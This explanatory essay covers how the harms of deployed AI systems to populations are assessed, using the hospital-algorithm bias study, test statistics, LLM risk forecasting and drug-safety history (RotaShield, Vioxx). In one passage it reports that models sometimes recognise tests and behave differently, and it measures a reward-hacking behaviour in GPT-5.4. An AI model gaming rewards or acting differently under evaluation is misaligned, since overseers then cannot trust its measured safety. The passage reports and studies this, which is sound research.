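# How to assess the harm that deployed AI systems do to populations and societies

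## What software testing shows, and the harms it leaves out

Assessing the harm of a deployed AI system means finding out what happens to people and the institutions they share once the system is in ordinary use. Assessors borrow methods from software engineering, social science and official statistics, and from the way medicine tracks the effects of drugs. Assessing harm differs from testing software because a system can work exactly as its developers specified and still leave people worse off.

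A well-documented case comes from the United States, where many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing attention and appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to choose who gets one. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people there each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores that one widely used algorithm had given to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital with the patients' medical records.

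The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost went into the programme automatically, and the hospital referred those between the 55th and 97th to their own doctors for a decision. The algorithm predicted cost well. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients at the median score went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059.

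Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Yet Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The study attributes this gap to barriers such as transport and work, and to worse relations with the health system. An accurate forecast of spending therefore made Black patients look healthier than they were.

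To see how this affected selection, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those picked automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is a benchmark that no working product would reach, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which a predictor cannot know in advance. Retraining made a smaller difference. The top-risk group was 14.1% Black when a new model was trained to predict cost, and 26.7% Black when one was trained in the same way to predict chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million of its own records and found the same bias. When it worked with the researchers to predict a mix of health and cost, the excess of illness among Black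 patients at a given score fell by 84%.

The error was in the specification, the statement of what a system is supposed to do, which engineers test its code against. The specification used cost, but the hospitals needed a measure of patients' need. Nothing in the study points to a coding error.

### How software assurance works

Software assurance is the set of methods engineers use to justify confidence in a program, and nearly all of it depends on the specification. For the hospital algorithm, part of the specification might read: from last year's claims, estimate next year's total spending for every enrolled patient, do not use race, and flag everyone above the 97th percentile. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper about flight control, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli wrote that "software is either correct or incorrect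 with respect to its specification".

Programmers write unit tests from the specification. Each test runs one small component on an input whose right answer they already know. An invented patient with three claims of $100 should produce a total of $300, and a patient with no claims should produce zero rather than a crash. System tests run the whole product. For example, a tester loads the records of a fictitious hospital and compares the list of flagged patients with a list worked out by hand. Engineers gauge how thorough the tests are by measuring coverage, for instance the share of the program's branches (its either/or points) that at least one test passed through. Low coverage means that code is untested, but even tests that pass through every branch of the cost predictor could fail to check anything about patients' health, because none of the code deals with health.

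Tests try only some of the possible inputs, whereas a formal proof covers every permitted one. Engineers write the specification in mathematical logic and prove, usually with a computer checking the steps, that the program meets it. This is laborious, and Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that it is feasible only when designers build the system with proof in mind. The proof also does not check whether the specification itself is right. Engineers could correctly prove that the hospital code computes its cost estimate without error, and the same patients would still miss out.

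Hazard analysis instead starts with the ways people could come to harm. Analysts list these, trace each one back to its possible causes, and add requirements or safeguards to block them. An entry for the hospital algorithm might be "a very sick patient receives a low score". Analysts tracing its causes would fairly quickly come to patients who are ill but spend little, and then ask who those patients are. Of the methods in this group, hazard analysis is the most likely to expose a bad specification, but it catches only the harms that someone on the team thinks to list.

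The last step is the assurance case (in safety work, a safety case), a written argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument is broken into smaller claims, each with its own evidence, so that a reviewer can challenge any of them. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) points to AMLAS, a framework for building such a case for a machine-learning component from a hazard analysis, a plan for managing data, and evidence that it works under realistic conditions.

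Engineers divide this work into verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it serves its purpose where people use it. The hospital algorithm would probably have passed verification, because its scores tracked cost well for both groups. Validation required comparing the scores with a measure of need that the algorithm had not been trained to predict, and splitting the results by group.

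The health measure must be chosen carefully, because a count of chronic conditions relies on diagnoses, and people who rarely see a doctor receive few of them. The count may well have understated how ill the Black patients were, so Obermeyer and colleagues also used laboratory values and vital signs, such as long-run blood sugar and blood pressure, which gave the same result. They also found that doctors, who had the final say over most enrolments, corrected very little of the disparity. The patients enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been picked at random within each band of scores, at the rate at which doctors enrolled from that band.

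### What a clean test run proves

Even within its own terms, testing supports weaker claims than people tend to draw from it. Suppose testers run a system n times and see no failure. Let p be the unknown chance of failure on any one run. If the runs are independent and p stays the same throughout, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

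(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is a shortcut for the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for small groups of patients. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, advise using the shortcut only with 30 observations or more. They give the example of a hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds and sees no cardiac arrests. The true risk could still be as high as 3%.

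Suppose a software team completes 30,000 test runs without a failure. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3/30,000, or one in 10,000 (the exact formula gives 0.0000999). That may be low enough for a tool that a clinic uses twenty times a day, but a service that handles ten million requests a day could fail 1,000 times daily and still be consistent with the test results. The team would need three million runs without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

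The bound is a worst case, so it would be wrong to report it as the expected rate. Quigley and colleagues suggest 2/(5n) as a rough best estimate after n runs without a failure. For 30,000 runs, that is one failure in 75,000.

Testing would take too long to show that software meets very high safety standards. Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Littlewood likewise concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

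The team's bound holds only if the test runs resemble real use. Suppose that 1% of real conversations with a chatbot are long exchanges with people in distress, that the test set contains none, and that the system fails in 5% of them. Its overall failure rate is then 0.05%, or one in 2,000, which is five times the bound that the team calculated. More tests of the same sort would not reveal these failures, even if the team ran them every day for a year.

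The formula also assumes that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise medical studies, recommends that when a study reports "zero events", reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. If software testers' checks catch only half of all failures, the bound doubles, and 30,000 clean runs support a claim of at most one failure in 5,000 runs.

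Test results can also lack independence because many of them come from the same prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 responses to 90 prompts from each language model it tested. These responses give much more evidence about those 90 prompts than about prompts in general. If none of the 90 had ever produced a failure, the rule of three would still allow up to 3.3% of all such prompts to produce failures, because the relevant sample is the 90 prompts. The study predicts the number of failures in a deployment by multiplying the measured failure rate by the expected number of queries. It presents the result as a first approximation that holds only for independent queries under fixed conditions. The prediction also depends on the definition of failure. The study calculates it three times, first counting only harmful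 replies, then adding replies in which the model should have refused but did not, then adding gibberish.

### Why language models are harder to test

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Zhou observes that ordinary testing assumes that the same input gives the same output and that somebody can say what the right output is. Language models meet neither condition, because a model usually picks its words partly by chance, and many of its tasks, such as summarizing a medical record, have no single right answer to check against. A prompt that got a safe answer once may therefore get an unsafe one later. Testers instead rely on human reviewers, sets of reference questions, or a second model that grades the first.

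A product's behaviour can also change when its own code does not. When the model's supplier releases a new version, or someone updates the documents from which the model draws its answers, earlier test results no longer describe the current system. Zhou recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests after each such change and monitoring the system in between.

A cost predictor has one purpose, but people use a general chatbot for homework, legal letters, code, companionship and medical worries. Nobody has written, or could write, a specification that defines correct behaviour across all of these uses. Developers specify only some behaviours, such as refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent and not revealing personal data. Much of what the system does to its users falls outside these rules, so testers have no specification to check it against.

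The volume of queries in deployment makes this problem worse. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical evaluation set holds hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They give two reasons a test might miss a failure. Real queries may differ from the test queries, as in the example of people in distress. But even when both come from the same source, the much larger number of real queries will include rarer prompts that the test never drew.

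Their method addresses the second reason. They estimate the probability that each test prompt would produce a bad answer, which is often tiny but above zero, rather than record only whether it did. They take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities, fit a line describing how the extremes grow with the number of prompts, and extend the line to the size of the deployment. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. That margin is wide, but the forecasts are still far more informative than a list of passes and fails. Parulekar (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, points out that random sampling cannot measure the probability of the rarest failures at all.

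In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) give three reasons why standard safety tests are poor predictors of how often a model will misbehave once released. The tests cover too few kinds of use, test designers choose prompts because they are likely to make a model misbehave, and models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. So the team took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply.

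The forecasts were informative overall, but one was far too low. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a behaviour it calls calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking (scoring well in training in a way the developers did not intend). After release it found 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as many. Although the test used real user messages, most of the error seems to have come from its simulated environment, such as software tools that did not respond as they do in the live product.

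Even if researchers could state the exact rate of every listed misbehaviour before release, they would only have a count of replies. A benchmark, meaning a standard set of questions with a scoring rule, also grades only the system's output. Neither measures what happens to the person who reads it. Someone given a wrong dosage might check with a pharmacist or might take the pills. Replies that any grader would pass may also cause harm. A student who gets clear, correct answers to every exercise might learn less than one who had to struggle, and researchers would have to test the student to find out.

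### Harm to populations and to shared institutions

A population-level harm is a rise in the frequency or severity of harm among everyone exposed to a system. It may be impossible to trace in any one person. A societal harm is damage to shared conditions or institutions, such as labour markets or public debate, and it can affect people who have never used the system.

Both definitions imply a comparison. If a system raised the rate of something, the rate would have been lower without it. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people without the system. Nobody can observe it, because the same people cannot both use and not use a system over the same months, so every method for measuring effects relies on a believable substitute. Kusner and Loftus (2020) add in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that data alone rarely show which causal explanation is right, since several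 can produce the same data set, and that researchers need experiments or expert knowledge to choose between them.

The hospital study shows how easy it is to overlook the counterfactual. It established that the algorithm passed over sicker patients, and what other algorithms would have done with the same records. It did not establish how many people became more ill or died because they did not get a place. It also did not compare the algorithm with doctors choosing unaided, who might have done better or worse. Whether a system is judged to have done harm can depend on the comparator, which is the condition against which a study compares use of the system.

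Harms also differ in how they are distributed, which decides what sort of evidence could reveal them.

Some harms are rare and severe. If a chatbot led one user in a million each month to a serious injury, a service with 100 million users would cause 100 such injuries a month. A trial with 10,000 participants would almost certainly produce none. But each case is conspicuous, and a family, doctor or journalist may connect it with the system.

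By contrast, a small harm spread over many people can be impossible to detect in individual cases. Suppose 10% of a population of ten million would have had a spell of depression this year anyway, and a widely used product raises this to 10.5%. That is 50,000 additional people, but they make up only about one in 21 of the 1,050,000 total cases. For any single patient, the most likely conclusion is that the product played no part. Doctors examining cases one at a time could reach that conclusion every time, be right in most cases, and never detect the harm. Only a comparison of rates would reveal it. The patients whom the hospital algorithm passed over were in much the same position, since none of them could have told from a letter, or the lack of one, that the score was skewed.

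Even a comparison of rates between users and non-users can miss harms to shared institutions. Suppose that employers have long used application letters to judge how much care a candidate takes, and that language models now let everybody send a polished one. The letters no longer show who is careful, so employers rely on personal contacts or the name of the university instead. Careful candidates without connections are then less likely to be hired, whether or not they used a language model themselves. A study comparing applicants who use language models with applicants who do not could find no difference, because the change affects both groups.

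### What NIST's monitoring categories cover

Because tests before release leave so many questions open, attention has turned to monitoring systems in use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) surveyed this practice in a March 2026 report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4). For the report, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, and sorted what people monitor into six categories. The right-hand column of the table illustrates each category with the hospital algorithm.

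| Category | NIST's question, in brief | For the hospital algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do scores still predict cost after prices change? |
| Operational | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? | Does every clinic receive its scores on time? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | What do doctors do with a referral? |
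| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Could a clinic inflate its claims to win places? |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Does the handling of records meet privacy law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do sicker patients across the country miss out on care? |

Before Obermeyer and colleagues published their study, a hospital could have diligently monitored what the first row covers and reported good results every quarter without detecting the bias, which falls under the last row.

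Rao and colleagues single out human factors as possibly underexplored, because that category drew the widest range of complaints. Large-scale impacts looks less settled in a more basic sense, because workshop participants were still asking how to define impact and how to tell whether an adverse event falls more heavily on certain groups. The literature offered little on how an organisation might build measures of well-being into its routine. Participants also raised doubts about what to measure in monitoring generally, and such doubts dominate the report's account of compliance. For functionality, they were more concerned with how to monitor than with what to monitor.

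Incident logs, the usual tool for learning about failures, fit this category badly because a log needs a dated event and somebody to report it. The NIST paper cites earlier work on how incident databases could record a harm that is "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level". The 50,000 extra cases of depression would be such a harm. Records of use also have limits. Clio's developers, whose tool Anthropic uses to analyse conversations with its models, caution that chat data do not directly show a system's full effects on society. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run a private copy, and there may be no central records to examine.

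To keep the task manageable, Rao and colleagues also restrict the report to measurements of an AI system and the components that interact with it directly. They leave out societal indicators, broader economic trends and the spread of AI models. This is reasonable for a guide to monitoring systems, but an assessor who used its six categories as a checklist could complete every row and still have no figures for employment, examination results or suicide in the places where people use the system. Those figures have to come from schools, employers, hospitals and statistical offices rather than the system's own logs.

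## How medicine assesses the effects of drugs on populations

Medicine has long had to look for harms that no single patient's case reveals. Before a drug goes on sale, companies test it in trials of increasing size. Afterwards, regulators collect reports of suspected reactions, and researchers compare illness rates between people who took the drug and people who didn't. The vaccine RotaShield and the painkiller Vioxx, both withdrawn from the US market, show which harms each method tends to find and which it misses.

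Congress made the US rules in response to disasters, as the drug-safety scientist Graham (2004) recounted in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*. In 1938, after a medicine made with antifreeze killed about 100 children, Congress required companies to submit safety information before selling a drug. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects in an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 children overseas, it also required substantial evidence that the drug works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews this evidence and decides whether the company may sell the drug.

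### From the first trial to approval

The table follows the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to research on human subjects.

| Stage | Main question | People |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | How much can the body tolerate, and what are the immediate side effects? | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers |
| Phase 2 | What side effects do people with the disease have, and does the drug seem to help? | Up to several hundred |
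| Phase 3 | Does the drug benefit the patients it is meant for, and does it have less common side effects? | 300 to 3,000 |
| Phase 4 | What else emerges once the drug is on sale? | Several thousand |

Before each trial, the company writes a protocol that sets out who may take part, what dose they will get, what the researchers will measure and how they will analyse the results. According to the FDA, about 70% of drugs go on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25–30% from phase 3. At those rates, six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases.

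Phase 3 lasts one to four years and supplies most of the safety data. It is usually a large randomised trial, which assigns people at random to the drug or a comparator, so any differences between the two groups in age, habits and general health should be due to chance. But even a trial of 3,000 people is small compared with the number who may later take the drug. By the rule of three, a reaction that none of the 3,000 suffers could still affect up to one user in 1,000, or 1,000 people in every million.

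In the podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* (Sullivan, Carpenter and colleagues), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter explains that the FDA approves a drug for a particular disease (its indication), at a particular dose and by a particular route, such as injection. The company can add indications if it produces evidence for them. By contrast, nobody sets an indication or a dose for a general-purpose chatbot.

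Carpenter also describes approvals based on surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. A cancer trial might measure whether tumours shrink, because waiting to see who survives would take years. But the surrogate may be a poor measure of the real outcome, much as medical spending was a poor measure of medical need in the hospital algorithm. Carpenter therefore wants some follow-up after any approval of this kind.

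### RotaShield and the problem of rare reactions

RotaShield was the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The United States licensed it in August 1998. In some infants it caused intussusception, a condition in which one segment of the bowel folds into another and blocks the bowel. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later estimated in *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases for every 10,000 infants who received it.

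Suppose that the extra risk is 1 in 10,000 and that a trial vaccinates 10,000 infants. The formula for a run of clean software tests also gives the chance that none of them has the reaction:

0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37

In other words, 37% of such trials would contain no case caused by the vaccine. Only about 7,000 infants received RotaShield itself before licensing, and 50% of trials with that many vaccinated infants would contain no such case. Researchers would have to vaccinate about 30,000 infants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

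One case would also prove little, because infants develop intussusception without any vaccine. The CDC puts the usual rate at about three to five in every 10,000 children during the first year of life. Across 27 trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines, doctors found five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 infants who received a placebo. The rate was higher in the vaccinated group, but that group held 68% of the infants, so at least five of the six cases would fall in it 39% of the time even if the vaccines had no effect. All five followed a second or third dose, whereas the later investigations found the greatest risk after the first. Some of the trial cases may well have been coincidence.

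The trials did show what to watch for. The manufacturer listed intussusception on the package insert as a possible reaction, and the government's vaccine advisers asked for surveillance after licensing. Much of that surveillance relied on the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA and the CDC run together. Manufacturers must pass on any report they receive, while doctors and families may send in their own.

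By early July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* compares this with the number expected by chance. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses by June, and one week after each dose adds up to about 29,000 infant-years. Before the vaccine existed, New York hospitals admitted 51 infants with the condition per 100,000 infant-years, so about 15 cases would be expected in the week after a dose. The CDC's own range was 14 to 16. Only 11 of the reported infants vaccinated before June had fallen ill within a week of a dose.

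The reports, then, included no more cases than expected without the vaccine, but the CDC did not rely on that count because it knew that doctors and parents report only some of the cases they see. The timing also suggested that the vaccine was responsible, since 12 of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose, while coincidental cases would be spread over the following months. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a parent is more likely to blame a vaccine for an illness that begins three days later than for one that begins after two months.

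To settle the matter, researchers needed to know how many infants had been vaccinated and how many had not. Kaiser Permanente, which runs health plans and hospitals in California, had vaccinated 9,802 infants in the northern part of the state. Its rate in the week after a dose was 314 cases per 100,000 infant-years, compared with 45 among infants who were never vaccinated. After adjustment for age, the risk was 5.7 times as high. But the rate of 314 came from a single case, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase in risk (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 0.7 to 50 times. Minnesota's health department found a similar rate of 292 in the week after vaccination.

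Both results supported the reports, though neither was conclusive. In July 1999 the CDC recommended postponing the vaccine. Waiting would do relatively little harm, since the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country. Two larger investigations then found that the risk was 20 to 30 times the expected level in the two weeks after the first dose. In October the advisers withdrew their recommendation, and the manufacturer took RotaShield off the market. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* notes that the decision might not suit countries where rotavirus does more harm. The virus killed 20 to 40 children a year in the United States, compared with an estimated 600,000 worldwide.

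The companies that developed the next two vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, ran far larger trials. Each involved more than 60,000 children, and neither found an increased risk of intussusception (Yih, *Risk of Intussusception after Rotavirus Vaccination*, 2014). In the RotaTeq trial (*Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine*, 2006), 34,035 infants received the vaccine and 34,003 received a placebo. Within 42 days of a dose, six vaccinated infants and five in the placebo group had intussusception. If RotaTeq had been as dangerous as RotaShield, the vaccinated group would have had about three to seven extra cases. The result therefore made a risk as large as RotaShield's unlikely, but it could not exclude a smaller one.

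### Interpreting voluntary reports

VAERS is an example of spontaneous reporting, in which an agency waits for people to report suspected reactions. It is cheap, covers a whole country from the first day of sale, and doesn't require anyone to predict the reactions. In *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) suggests the FDA's incident database as a possible model for AI, but warns of over-reporting if nobody clearly defines what belongs in it.

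An agency that receives thousands of reports has to decide which to pursue. Often it does not know how many people took each drug, so analysts compare reports with other reports. The proportional reporting ratio compares a reaction's share of the reports for one drug with its share of the reports for all other drugs. Suppose that an agency holds these reports:

| | Reports of the reaction | Reports of anything else | Total |
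|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 99,800 | 100,000 |

The ratio is

(a/(a+b)) / (c/(c+d)) = (20/1,000) / (200/100,000) = 0.02/0.002 = 10

The reaction makes up ten times as large a share of this drug's reports as of other drugs' reports, but people who take the drug are not necessarily ten times as likely to have the reaction. The table does not show how many people took the drug, and the ratio would be 10 whether the 20 reports came from 10,000 users or ten million.

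The ratio can also change when the risk does not. If a news story about a harmless rash prompts 1,000 extra reports for the drug, the reaction's share falls to 20 in 2,000 and the ratio drops to 5. If the story is about the reaction itself and prompts 40 extra reports of it, the ratio rises to about 29. Ratios based on few reports are also unreliable, since a single report of the reaction among 50 would give a ratio of 10. Analysts therefore treat a high ratio as a signal to investigate. They read the individual reports and look for other explanations, such as the age of the people who take the drug. If those don't explain the pattern, they start a study that counts the drug's users.

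Under-reporting can distort the ratio because people more readily report an illness that is sudden, follows soon after a dose or has been in the news. If they instead reported one case in ten of everything, all four counts would shrink by the same factor and the ratio would stay the same.

The RotaShield figures allow a rough estimate of how many cases went unreported. The Kaiser infants received an average of 1.7 doses each. If that held nationally, the 1.5 million doses given by June 1999 went to about 880,000 infants. At one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants, the vaccine would have caused between 88 and 176 cases, on top of about 15 that would have occurred by chance in the week after a dose. VAERS received 14 reports for infants vaccinated in that period, or between one in seven and one in fourteen of the total cases. The true number of vaccinated infants is unknown, so this is only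 an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Later reports support the idea that many cases had gone unreported. In July the system held 12 reports of infants who fell ill within a week of vaccination. By mid-October it held 57 confirmed and presumptive cases of this kind, according to Relias Media's *Rotavirus Vaccine*. Few infants can have received the vaccine after the July announcement, so fewer were at risk even as the count rose. Most of the new reports probably concerned children who had fallen ill some time before anyone reported it.

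### Vioxx and the problem of common illnesses

A doctor is likely to report a bowel obstruction a few days after a vaccination, because it is striking, but not a heart attack in an older patient with arthritis, because such patients have heart attacks anyway. Voluntary reports therefore could not establish whether the arthritis drug Vioxx was dangerous.

Vioxx was Merck's brand name for rofecoxib, a painkiller designed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs. The FDA approved it in May 1999 for osteoarthritis, acute pain and period pain. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told the Senate in 2004 that about 5,000 patients had taken Vioxx in studies before approval, and that those studies had shown no increase in heart attacks or strokes. The evidence on ulcers came from endoscopy, in which doctors look at the stomach through a tube. Merck then ran a larger trial, VIGOR, to test whether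 Vioxx also caused fewer serious stomach problems, such as bleeding.

The VIGOR trial assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to either a high dose of Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen (Mukherjee, 2001). Twenty patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen, over almost exactly the same total time on treatment. The risk was therefore five times as high on Vioxx (95% confidence interval 1.68 to 20.13). The article that reported the trial in 2000 left out three of the heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group. The journal's editors later wrote in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that at least two of the article's authors had known of the three cases more than four months before publication.

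VIGOR compared Vioxx with naproxen rather than a placebo, because patients in severe pain could not reasonably go without treatment. The higher rate of heart attacks on Vioxx could therefore mean that Vioxx caused them or that naproxen prevented them, and Merck favoured the second explanation. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) combined the observational studies of naproxen and found that it reduced heart attacks by about 14%, far too little to account for the result.

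In April 2002 the FDA added the VIGOR findings to the drug's label and advised against long-term use of the high dose. According to Graham, the change did not affect how often doctors prescribed that dose. Studies of patients' records gave mixed results. Kweder argued that it is hard in such studies to separate a drug's effect from those of smoking, diabetes and other causes of heart disease, and that placebo-controlled trials offered the best chance of an answer.

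APPROVe, the trial that settled the argument over Vioxx, was designed to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues) describes how the trial assigned 2,586 patients to a standard dose of Vioxx or a placebo. A committee that did not know which patients had taken Vioxx reviewed each suspected heart attack, stroke or other clotting event. It confirmed events in 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years. The relative risk was 1.92, with a confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.11. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide in September 2004. MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity* reports that the totals in a later follow-up were 76 and 46.

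As with depression, doctors could not have recognised this harm by looking at individual patients. Among 1,000 people who took Vioxx for a year, about 15 had a clotting event, and roughly eight of them would have had one without the drug.

The difference between the APPROVe groups became visible only after 18 months. This does not show that shorter use was safe, because a trial of this size has few events early on and could easily miss a difference. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* found little evidence that the relative risk depended on how long a trial lasted.

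The same study examined when the danger could first have been known. It combined 18 randomised trials of Vioxx in date order, recalculating the result as each one was added, a method called cumulative meta-analysis. By the end of 2000 the trials included 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk was 2.30, with an interval of 1.22 to 4.33. The study concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. Whether or not withdrawal was the right response at that point, the calculation could have been done by combining existing trials as they accumulated, without recruiting new patients.

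### Estimating how many people Vioxx harmed

A relative risk does not say how many people a drug has harmed. To estimate that, analysts multiply three quantities:

excess cases = years of use × usual rate × (relative risk − 1)

At the rates found in APPROVe, a million people taking Vioxx for a year would have had 1,000,000 × 0.0078 × 0.92, or about 7,200, extra clotting events. The number is large because heart attacks and strokes are already common. The same relative risk for a disease that one person in a million gets each year would add about one case among a million people.

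Graham and colleagues at Kaiser Permanente estimated relative risks from ordinary prescribing. They identified patients who had filled prescriptions for painkillers of this type and then had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease. They matched each one with up to four similar patients without such an event and compared which drugs the two groups had been taking. This design, called a case-control study, suits outcomes that would take a very large trial to observe. The risk was 3.7 times as high on high-dose Vioxx as on Celebrex, a rival drug, and 1.5 times as high on low-dose Vioxx.

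An FDA memo based on this study estimated the toll at 27,785 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths between 1999 and 2003, according to California Healthline's *FDA Officials Delayed, Discounted Study on Safety Risks of Vioxx*. Graham told the Senate that this was extremely conservative. Using the relative risks from VIGOR and APPROVe instead, he estimated 88,000 to 139,000 excess cases in the United States, of which 30–40% were probably fatal. The acting head of the FDA's drug centre called Graham's estimates "irresponsible" and "junk science", according to KFF Health News' *FDA Allows Research on Painkiller Vioxx by Graham To Be Published*. Merck's chief executive said that the available data were insufficient for any estimate, as Pink Sheet's *Merck, FDA Dispute Safety Reviewer's Estimate Of Vioxx-Related Events* reports.

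Much of the gap comes from the last term in the formula. For the low dose, replacing the Kaiser study's relative risk of 1.5 with the trials' value of about 2 doubles the number of excess cases. Graham's higher range also uses VIGOR's fivefold risk, which is based on 24 heart attacks and a comparison with naproxen, so the range is less certain than its limits suggest. Merck's position still seems too strong. Prescription records show roughly how much people used the drug, and the trials show that it raised the risk. An estimate is therefore possible if it comes with a wide range, and even the lowest figure is in the tens of thousands.

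### Active surveillance in linked health records

The Kaiser study took nearly three years. The FDA set up the Sentinel Initiative to build a standing system that could answer such questions more routinely, using electronic health data. Mini-Sentinel's *Intussusception Risk After Rotavirus Vaccination In U.S. Infants*, a report from one part of the initiative, explains that outside partners provide access to the data and help analyze it. Sentinel is a form of active surveillance, because researchers search the records for illness themselves instead of depending on a doctor or parent to suspect a link.

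The report concerns the two vaccines that replaced RotaShield. Researchers used billing and diagnosis codes in three health plans' records from 2004 to mid-2011 to find vaccinated infants and possible cases of intussusception. Because codes contain errors, the researchers then checked the diagnoses and vaccinations against medical records.

The main analysis included only vaccinated infants and compared their rate of intussusception in the first 7 or 21 days after a dose with their rate at another time. Comparing each infant with itself removes the effect of lasting differences between families who vaccinate and families who do not. But the risk of intussusception changes quickly in the first months of life, so analysts have to adjust for age separately. A second analysis compared the rate during vaccinated time with the rate during unvaccinated time.

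The journal version, *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014), reports about 1.5 extra cases for every 100,000 first doses of RotaTeq (confidence interval 0.2 to 3.2), roughly a tenth of RotaShield's risk. The RotaTeq trial found no increase, but a risk of this size would have produced only about half an extra case among its 34,035 vaccinated infants. The health plans' records covered 507,874 first doses, enough to expect about eight extra cases. The study says that the risk must be weighed against the vaccine's benefits. In the trial, RotaTeq cut hospital admissions and emergency visits for the main types of rotavirus by 94.5%.

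Half a million first doses still gave a wide confidence interval. The main analysis of Rotarix, based on 53,638 first doses, had less power to detect an increase and found no significant one. Linked records also cover only people enrolled with the organisations that supply the records, and only illnesses that lead to medical care.

Above all, the method requires a record of who used the product and when. Clinics and pharmacies create one when they bill an insurer for a vaccine or a prescription, but these records leave out painkillers bought without a prescription. Hospital records do not routinely show that a patient has spent months talking to a chatbot. To study AI in the same way, researchers would have to link the developer's usage records to health records, which raises privacy problems, or ask patients about their use.

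## Impact assessment: deciding what to measure before deployment

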